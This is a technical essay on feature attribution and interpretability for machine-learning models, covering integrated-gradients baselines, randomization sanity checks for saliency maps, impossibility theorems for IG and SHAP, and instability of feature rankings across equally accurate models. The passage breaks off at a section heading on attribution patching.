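- With the map for 2025, they explain why 2022 was cooler by 0.3°C. The scores were small.

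A climate scientist could want any of these answers, but someone who saw only one of the three maps, without its baseline, could easily mistake which question it answers.

Leaving the baseline unstated, as gradient times input does, doesn't solve the problem, because the method still implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Higgs and colleagues point out that for the Lorenz system in its original units, the scores explain departures from a state the system never visits, where all three variables are zero.

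The argument works well for the temperature maps because a person can put each baseline into words. It is weaker for photographs. IG with a black baseline explains why the network's score for "husky" is higher for this photograph than for a black rectangle, but people are not interested in that comparison. The black image is only a way to remove information, and people read the result as if it did not depend on that choice. Stating the baseline openly is still better than hiding it, but it does not make an arbitrary comparison useful.

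A question that names the comparison also fixes the baseline. If someone asks "Why is this month's forecast higher than last month's?", the baseline is last month's input, a real case that the model has already processed. The question about the pre-industrial period nearly does the same, although someone still has to pick the years to average. The blood sugar problem also eases once the doctor asks why this patient is at higher risk than a healthy one. A healthy reading then replaces zero as the baseline, so a patient with no blood sugar gets the large score that everyone expects.

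Medical images also come near this standard. The natural comparison for a diseased scan is the same patient's scan without the disease. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, a method that tries to produce such a baseline. An image generator edits the scan until the classifier's output is close to zero. The method then moves between the two scans through the generator's internal representation instead of fading one picture into the other, so the images along the way should look more like scans. The comparison is meaningful to a doctor, but the task does not determine which healthy version of the scan to use. That depends on what the generator learned about healthy scans, and it was trained together with the classifier that the scores are supposed to explain.

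The choice of baseline is less clear for a refused loan application. Asking why it was refused rules out a baseline of zeros, but the baseline could still be all approved applicants, approved applicants with similar incomes, or the most similar application that would have been approved.

The task helps least in choosing a baseline when someone only wants to know what a model relies on, because that question includes no comparison. A researcher who suspects that the wolf and husky classifier uses the snow can replace the snow with grass and see whether the prediction changes. This is a fair test, and the result could easily contradict the suspicion. But only someone who already suspects the snow would think to use grass as the baseline.

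## What do randomization tests show about saliency methods?

A randomization test leaves the input alone and changes the network, so it doesn't require choosing replacement values. Adebayo and colleagues designed two such tests and called them sanity checks because they expected researchers to run them before relying on a method.

### The two tests

In the weight test, researchers compute a saliency map for an image using a trained network. They then replace the weights of the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers and recompute the map for the same image. They continue downward, one layer or block at a time, until no learned weights remain. A variant randomizes a single layer and keeps the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

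The label test asks whether a map depends on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and train a new network until it gets over 95% of these labels right. The network can only do this by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They argue that if a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

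They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a small network of dense layers, which they trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). To compare maps they used four measures:

- rank correlation of the scores with their signs;
- rank correlation of the absolute values of the scores;
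- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and gives 1 for identical ones;
- the correlation between descriptions of the edges in the two pictures, known as histograms of gradients.

Two maps of pure noise scored close to zero on nearly all of these measures, so a high score means the maps share something.

### Which methods passed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed in the weight test, no matter which layers or how many the researchers randomized. For a network that estimated children's ages from hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture as it did for a copy with random weights, so a doctor could not have learned from it how the trained network judged age. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but those for the network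 trained on shuffled labels still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed near the top of the range, as it did for the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves.

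### The split verdict on integrated gradients

For IG and gradient times input, the similarity measures disagreed. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the correlation of absolute values and the two image-based measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many blocks had been randomized.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, a reply to an earlier version of the work, traced the high correlation on MNIST to two choices in the analysis. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, so with a black baseline their IG scores are zero for any network, and they tie for last place in both maps. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is

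$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1 + p + p^2}$$

For $p = 0.8$ this is 0.98, although the two networks have nothing in common. The other choice was to ignore signs. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison for 50 digits, and the result depended almost entirely on how they compared the maps:

| What they compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
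| Signed values, all pixels | About 0 |

The middle row does not reach zero because randomizing the weights changes the gradients in IG's formula but not the pixel's distance from the baseline. Let $x_i$ be the pixel's value with a black baseline, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the average gradients in the trained and the random network. The scores are $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$. If the gradients are unrelated and as often positive as negative, the signed scores are uncorrelated. Their sizes still share the factor $x_i$. On a logarithmic scale the size of the first score is $\log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$, so the correlation between the two is

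$$\frac{V_x}{V_x + V_g}$$

where $V_x$ is the variance of the log pixel values and $V_g$ that of the log gradients, which I take to be equal in both networks. If pixels and gradients vary equally, the correlation is 0.5. Sundararajan and Taly measured the same effect by multiplying digits by random vectors and got 0.42, close to where their randomized networks settled. Adebayo and colleagues did a similar experiment with random gradients and also concluded that the input dominates the product, especially for images that are mostly background.

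Each side is right about a different use of the scores. The signed numbers, which a lender would use to find reasons to refuse a loan, respond to the model's weights, but a picture of their absolute values mostly shows the original photograph. Sundararajan and Taly propose showing positive and negative scores in separate colours. In their pictures of an 8, parts of the digit changed colour as the weights became random. They do not claim that this makes IG trustworthy, and they agree that visualization needs more work because people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

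*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the input factor matters by removing it from IG. Without it, IG's maps for Inception looked random once the weights in roughly the top three layers had been randomized, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half that of ordinary IG. On a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a transformer for text, randomization completely changed the scores from both versions of IG. The input factor had little effect there because the numbers in a word's embedding form no visible pattern. The researchers also summed the scores over those numbers, so positive and negative scores cancelled.

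They conclude that these maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Part of that difference comes from using SSIM for images but cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. Their signed rank correlations on images also fell to about zero after the first layer. Their more useful advice is to compute every map with and without the input factor and see what changes.

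### Why random networks give sensible pictures

Edge detectors mark sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared their output with saliency maps and found the two strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. Edges often fall on the object that a network has classified, so a viewer who expects the network to use the object will take the edges for an explanation.

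Convolution helps to explain where the edges come from. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights at those nearby positions where the ReLU is switched on. A row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the brightness is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the filter's weights are 2, −1 and −0.5 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. In the flat parts the weighted sum is positive, every ReLU is on, and every pixel's gradient is $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. At the edge the sum is negative at two positions, their ReLUs switch off, and the gradients become

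$$\dots,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ -1.5,\ -0.5,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ \dots$$

The four values that differ surround the edge, even though I picked the weights arbitrarily and did no training. Not every filter behaves this way (one with only positive weights would stay on throughout), but a network has many filters. New random weights would change the four values, so the gradient would pass a numerical test, but the picture would still show an edge in the same place.

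Adebayo and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deeper networks, though they did not prove it. They also point out that random convolutional networks are known to produce useful representations of images. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may therefore still contain information about the architecture, but few people compute saliency maps for that purpose.

### When the task hides the difference

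For a picture of one digit on a black background, a good saliency map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because there is nothing else in the picture. The maps for the two networks can then match even if the saliency method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task is therefore a confounder, because it determines both the test images and the features the trained network learned to use. They designed tasks where a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one.

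In the simplest task, half of the MNIST digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to tell whole digits from damaged ones. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network, even on ordinary digits. In another task, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy, and each network's map highlighted what that network had learned to name. The last task paired a photograph from a group of classes that determined the label (such as espresso) with one from a group that did not (such as baboon). The map covered only the espresso for a network with 77% accuracy, but covered both the espresso and the baboon for a random network.

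Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all of these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is a set of example maps that they judged by eye, which the original tests showed to be unreliable. But a map that moves from two objects to one is a much larger change than a shift in texture, so I think the evidence is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights.

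This is compatible with the nearly identical maps that Selvaraju and colleagues got from guided backpropagation for "tiger cat" and "boxer". They used one network and changed only the class, whereas the networks in the espresso experiment had different weights throughout, including in the lower layers that determine which parts of an image get any response. Guided backpropagation may show what those layers respond to but little about which class the response supports.

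A method can also fail a randomization test without being at fault. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a version of MNIST with noise scattered over each image, where the brightness of the noise encoded the label. A trained network got over 99% of the test images right and a random network did no better than chance, yet expected gradients gave matching maps for both, which the test counts as a failure. Sturmfels and colleagues built the data to produce this result, so it does not show how often this happens. They add that networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet can have very different maps, so nobody knows in advance how different a random network's map should be.

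### Noise does well, and the lower layers survive

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. In removal tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred versions, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG by a wide margin. In the weight randomization test, the order was roughly the reverse.

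Their first explanation is that the weight test rewards noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with the same average, SSIM reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the scores are random numbers, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM, which is the best result a method can get. A program that ignored the network and printed fresh noise each time would come top. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of their good score may come from this and not from any sensitivity to what the network learned.

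The other explanation is the order of randomization. Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers as trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, whether or not its weights are random, so a faithful map has to stay dark there. Binder and colleagues also prove that strong activations tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives two equal-sized groups of activations, and those in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. If the strong group raises the neuron's output, the weak group has only about a 6% chance of raising it by at least as much.

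Many networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the network's class scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. A faithful saliency map should therefore have changed little, but the weight randomization test would have given it a lower score for that.

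These arguments are convincing about the weight test, but the removal test that exposed the conflict is a poor way to settle it. Blurring mostly removes fine detail, which is where guided backpropagation puts its scores, so blurring may favour that method. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomization has an effect at all, and never to rank the methods that show one.

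### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the randomization test, both of which randomize layers from the bottom up or all at once. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing. This raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad but hardly changed that of guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. By this estimate, the advantage that noise gives gradients accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

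Their other test drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, a number that is high when the scores are spread over many bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy from the original map $e$ to the map $\hat{e}$ of the fully randomized network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to have less orderly maps, so they count a larger rise in disorder as better. On this test guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. But a histogram does not record where the scores are. If the bright region moved from a bird's head to its tail with the same scores, $q$ would be zero, although the map would highlight a different part of the bird.

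A further experiment measured the tests' own reliability by checking whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revised tests usually did better than the original, but often by less than the uncertainty. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random scores.

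The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tried changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all of the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. This does not really contradict guided backpropagation's original failure, because Adebayo and colleagues failed a method when its maps stayed nearly the same, and a map can change measurably without looking different.

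### The network matters too

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran both tests on object detectors, which are networks that find objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. They applied guided backpropagation, IG and a SmoothGrad version of each to three detectors. For the weight test, they scored the randomized detectors' maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map still traced edges or still singled out the detected object.

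All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of IG scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. Random weights gave that detector's maps a checkerboard pattern, which kept their SSIM high even as the pattern shifted across the image. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method returns the ordinary gradient there, and its passing score is the ordinary gradient's score.

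Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. Their scores support this for two of the detectors, but on Faster R-CNN the method mattered a great deal. They used only 15 images and scored them subjectively. They also state in one place that every method passes the weight test and in another that SSD's explanations are insensitive to the weights, which shows how much the verdict depends on interpretation. For the label test, they trained a detector on sonar images of marine debris with random classes and disturbed boxes. The explanations from every method changed, but for some objects only in texture and intensity, which is a reason to run the test separately for each class.

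### What a failure and a pass license

A failed randomization test shows only that, for the network, images and map comparison used, the method's output does not distinguish the trained network from a random one. That is reason enough not to use the map to debug the network or to claim that the network learned to look at the object. A doctor who gets the same X-ray map from a random network should disregard it. But a failure does not justify rejecting the method everywhere, because guided backpropagation failed on ordinary digits and passed on damaged ones.

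Failing a randomization test also does not prove that a saliency map is wrong. Chadwick's check on Pettersson's assistants worked because everyone knew that the control should produce no flashes. A random network is not a blank control like that, because it still computes a function and some pixels affect its output more than others. Those may be the same pixels that affect the trained network. The test is much more informative when the correct maps for the two networks are known to differ, as in the tasks with two objects.

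A pass supports even less, since a method that outputs random numbers would pass. So would a buggy program that returned the gradient for "tiger cat" whenever someone asked about "boxer", because its output would depend on the weights and the labels. Both tests check whether a score depends on the network, not whether that dependence is the right one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed version of the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods at all.

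### Random networks as a control for newer tools

Researchers have since used the same control to find problems in tools for language models. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each latent stands for a concept the model uses. There are tens of thousands of latents, so researchers have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it. They then test whether a language model can use the description to tell which marked words really activate the latent. A high score is supposed to mean that the latent is interpretable.

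Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights, some kept the trained embeddings, and some used Pythia's weights from before training. For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, where each word received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

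The likely reason is similar to the one for edges. The input already identifies each word, and a random transformer passes that information along. A latent that responds to only one word is easy to describe, so it scores highly whether or not the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how many different words activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, latents responded to only one or a few words even in later layers.

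The trained models contained something the random ones lacked, and the standard scores missed it. This weakens the scores as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't discredit every latent found in a trained model. The result also depends on the setting. The scores separated trained from random models better at the smallest size, and earlier work on a one-layer model had found a clear difference. In work on models of chess games, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

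*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. The position paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, since feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, classifiers trained on activations and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes.

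A random network is only one possible comparison, and usually an uninteresting one, because nobody suspects a working classifier of having random weights. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a better comparison would be a second classifier trained on photographs where snow is equally common behind both animals. If a method highlighted the snow just as strongly for the second classifier, its map would not be evidence that the first relied on snow, even if the method had passed both of the original randomization tests.

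## What can be inferred from an attribution score about how a model behaves?

An attribution method can pass every randomization test and still lead people to wrong conclusions about a model. People usually take a large positive score for income to mean that a little more income would raise the output, and a score of zero to mean that the model ignores income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using IG or SHAP to draw inferences like these may be no better than guessing at random.

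### One score, opposite behaviour

Two models with a single feature show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 4x - 3x^2$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. By completeness, the scores must add up to that difference. Since there is only one feature, IG and SHAP give it a score of 1 in both models. But the slope at the input is +1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. If the feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.77.

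Suppose the feature is the number of credit accounts an applicant holds, in suitable units, and the output is an approval score. Under $g$, more accounts raise the score up to a point and then lower it, and this applicant is past that point. An attribution of +1 to the number of accounts is correct for both models, but opening another account would raise the applicant's score under $f$ and lower it under $g$.

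The slope of −2 is not a special case. Every function of the form

$$f_c(x) = x + c\,x(1 - x)$$

gets a score of 1, and its slope at the input is $1 - c$, which can be any number. The two models above have $c = 0$ and $c = 3$. The function $x(1-x)$ by itself gets a score of 0 and has a slope of −1, so a score of zero does not show that a model ignores a feature.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such an inference as a hypothesis test. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the output rises when the feature rises slightly, and the alternative is that it falls. The analyst sees the score but not the model, and decides whether to report a fall, if necessary by tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the analyst's rule is:

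- *Sensitivity* is the probability of reporting a fall when the output does fall.
- *Specificity* is the probability of not reporting a fall when the output rises.

Each is the worst case over all the models for which the hypothesis in question is true.

Suppose the analyst's rule is to report a fall with probability $p$ when the score is 1. For $g$, the rule is right with probability $p$, so its sensitivity is at most $p$. For $f$, it is right with probability $1 - p$, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$. Together these give

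$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the score and reports a fall with probability $p$ for every model reaches this limit exactly, and no rule that uses the score can do better.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues extends this inequality to every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP. Linearity means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. This makes it possible to carry the argument from one feature to many. Take a model that adds up a separate function for each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. IG and SHAP then both give feature $j$ the score

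$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X'_j)]$$

where $X'$ is drawn from the baseline distribution. Only the value at the input and the average over the baseline enter the formula. Two models that match on those two quantities get the same score, whatever else they do near the input.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the model class must be rich enough to contain functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition, because a ReLU network can bend at any point, given suitable weights. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the analyst is asking about. In the example, the neighbourhood might run from 0.9 to 1.1, which puts the baseline of 0 well outside it. With a baseline of 0.95, the score would be $f(1) - f(0.95)$, which is the model's change over part of the neighbourhood and therefore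 good evidence about how the model behaves there.

The less weight the baseline has outside the neighbourhood, the more the argument depends on extreme models. Suppose a tenth of the baseline's weight lies outside the neighbourhood, and a change in the model's local behaviour raises the average output over the baseline by 0.05. To keep the score the same, the output outside the neighbourhood has to fall by 0.5 on average. A function with unlimited range can always do this, but a model that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 may not be able to.

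The theorem applies to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, including IG and SHAP, and it rules out reliably inferring a model's local behaviour from their scores. Bilodeau and colleagues apply it to common tasks such as finding out whether a model relies on a spurious feature, like the snow behind the wolves, and advising someone how to get a different decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

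### How much the worst case matters

Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases, so a rule could be right about nearly every model that anyone trains and still fail to beat guessing in the theorem's sense because of one strange function with the wrong slope. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that people misread the scores of ordinary networks.

But the inference can also go wrong when nobody has picked the worst possible model, as a simple calculation with random models shows. Divide the distance from baseline to input into $k$ equal stretches and give the model an independent random slope on each, normally distributed around zero. The score depends on the sum of all the slopes, but the local behaviour depends only on the last one. Their signs differ with probability

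$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This is 25% for two stretches, 33% for four, and close to 50% for many. It is zero for a single stretch, because the model is then linear and the score and the slope always agree.

Trained models are not random draws, and their slopes on neighbouring stretches are probably related, so experiments are needed to find out how often the problem occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have already seen attribution methods fail in many cases, but we cannot tell from a collection of failures how common they are.

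Knowing something about the model's shape can make the inference valid. A lender can constrain a credit model so that, as income rises, the output either never falls or never rises. A positive score for an income above the baseline then implies that more income will not lower the output. It doesn't imply that more income will raise the output, since the applicant who earns 80,000 dollars may be on the flat part of the curve.

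### Gradients and the size of the step

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example, it distinguishes the two models, with +1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, it too can fail. At $x = 0.6$ the slope of $g$ is +0.4, but raising the feature to 0.8 lowers the output from 1.32 to 1.28.

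How small a step must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, so the gradient predicts the effect only of steps much shorter than 0.001. IG from 0 to 1 gives about 1.01, which describes the overall trend well. The two methods rank in the opposite order on $g$.

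Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction and the class of functions the model belongs to. The explanation rules out every function in the class that would have produced a different explanation. They call it informative if the remaining functions, as a set, are less able to fit random labels than the full class. This ability is a standard measure of complexity.

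By this definition, the gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any slope at the input and do something unrelated a tiny distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the analyst also knows that the slopes are limited in size and change slowly. A developer could supply that knowledge with the explanation, by stating how fast the gradient changes within a given distance of the input. For $g$, the gradient at the input is −2 and changes by 6 per unit. A step of 0.1 must therefore change the output by

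$$-2 \times 0.1 \pm \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 0.1^2 = -0.2 \pm 0.03$$

The actual change is −0.23. An applicant could act on a statement like this, whereas the gradient alone guarantees nothing about a step of any particular size.

Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Besides the average output, SHAP depends only on the model's outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can isolate those points in tiny regions and give any output elsewhere. The result holds even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in these models, but knowing a contribution at one input does not help predict the model at other inputs.

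SHAP is informative if the trees have limited depth, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, and the proof measures the reduction on a sample of at least $2^K$ points for trees of depth $K$, which is over a million for depth 20. The negative result is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies to an analyst who thinks arbitrarily deep trees are possible, not to someone who trained the model with a depth limit of four.

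### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. To find out whether increasing a feature would raise the output, an analyst can try many values in the relevant neighbourhood and count how often the output rises. In the one-feature example, a single run at 1.1 distinguishes $f$ from $g$.

The analyst still has to choose the neighbourhood and decide what the other features do while one of them changes. These choices are easier to defend than a baseline because they are part of the question being asked. For example, if an applicant could realistically earn 5,000 dollars more next year, that is the size of the change to test.

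However, repeated querying requires a question to test, and people often compute attributions because they don't have one yet. An attribution map can suggest a question, such as whether the classifier relies on the snow, which can then be tested by replacing the snow with grass. The theorem does not rule out this use, because attributions can be good enough for suggesting hypotheses even if they are a poor basis for conclusions.

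### Equally accurate models with different scores

The same data could also have produced another model that predicts just as well, and its attribution scores may differ even if the attribution method stays the same. Krishna and colleagues instead measured disagreement between different methods applied to one model.

Suppose income and rent always move in step, so that after scaling they have the same value in every record. Take an applicant for whom both are 1 and a baseline where both are 0. With absent features filled in from that baseline, IG and SHAP give these scores:

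| Model | Output for the applicant | Score of income | Score of rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{\text{income}}$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_{\text{rent}}$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.5\,x_{\text{income}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{rent}}$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $2\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{rent}}$ | 1 | 2 | −1 |

All four models give the same output for every record in the data, so no accuracy test on such data can distinguish them. They differ only on forms where income and rent don't have the relationship they have in the data. SHAP creates such forms when it switches in one feature at a time, and the gradients in IG measure what would happen if one field changed alone. Each row of scores is therefore correct for its own model, but the difference between rows comes entirely from cases that never occur. Günther and colleagues prove a related result for data in which two features are always equal. SHAP with independent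 fill-ins is not informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and average zero over the data, because changing the function off the data changes the scores without changing any real prediction.

### No ranking fits every good model

Caraker and colleagues turn this observation into an impossibility theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model. They ask for three properties:

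- A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A *complete* ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness as a property of IG and SHAP.

The theorem assumes that for any two correlated features, one possible model gives more importance to the first and another gives more importance to the second. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose that one model relies more on income and another more on rent. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say income above rent. A stable ranking then puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on rent.

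Caraker and colleagues checked their four-line proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and it needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. Lean cannot verify whether real models have that property. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must if training has a random element and treats the correlated features symmetrically, but acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

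Their experiments show that correlation alone does not make the order of two features in the SHAP ranking unstable. They trained 50 tree models with the XGBoost library on measurements of breast tumours. The largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed between models 48% of the time, where 50% would mean the order was random. Mean area and mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time, because one of them clearly matters more. On a set of 32,581 real loans, no pair of features had an unstable order, although several correlations were above 0.5.

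For neural networks trained on the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs changed order more than a tenth of the time, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Sampling noise in SHAP explains little of this. When Caraker and colleagues recomputed the scores for one fixed network with different background samples, only 11% of pairs changed order that often. The experiment's use of a different test set for each model explains more. When all the XGBoost models used the same training and test data, the share of such pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

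They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal changed depending on which model was used to explain the decision.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, averages the absolute SHAP values over many retrained models and reports ties between features that the average cannot separate. With 25 models, feature rankings were nearly stable on simulated data, but on the tumour data the order of perimeter and area still changed 30% of the time. That rate fell to zero for averages of 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every such average would contain the same models.

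One proposal is to use the averaged ranking in regulatory reports on credit decisions. The average seems a poor way to explain an individual refusal, because it describes 25 models and only one of them made the decision. If that model used rent and ignored income, it is inaccurate to give income and rent as equal reasons. The applicant may be entitled to know that the reason would have been different under another equally good model, but that is an objection to how the lender chose its model. The average is the better choice for a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer, since the quirks of a single model don't matter for that question.

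### Different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores across different kinds of models. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and kept the test cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of model pairs differed on at least one of their three highest-ranked features. Most pairs shared one or two of the three, and 8.0% shared none.

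Tree models' attributions agreed more with one another (average rank correlation 0.68) than with those of logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, such as education counting for more when someone also has experience. Trees can represent interactions that a plain linear model cannot, so the two kinds of model distribute credit differently.

The study is better evidence that the gap exists than of why it exists. Predictions count as identical in it when they give the same yes or no, even if one model's probability is 0.55 and the other's is 0.95. The attribution method also varied slightly, because the trees were scored with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression with KernelSHAP, which can treat missing features differently. To rule out randomness in training as a cause, Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost models trained with different seeds on the same data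 and found a correlation of exactly 1. But Caraker and colleagues note that XGBoost ignores the seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. The models were therefore probably identical, so the comparison cannot show how much retraining matters.

In a case study of US census data, XGBoost and logistic regression models predicted whether someone had a high income. For 200 people who got the same prediction from both models, marital status, relationship and occupation mostly had the highest attribution scores in XGBoost, while education, sex and age had the highest in logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression model and clear the XGBoost model. Both findings could be correct, since the models may use sex to different degrees, but neither would justify a claim about the data or about the next model the company deploys.

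## How closely does attribution patching match activation patching?

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model instead of drawing inferences from scores. Activation patching does this for the internal components of a language model, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results. Researchers can check any estimate by running the patch for that component and comparing the two results. These checks treat activation patching as correct without testing whether it is.

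### The effect and its estimate

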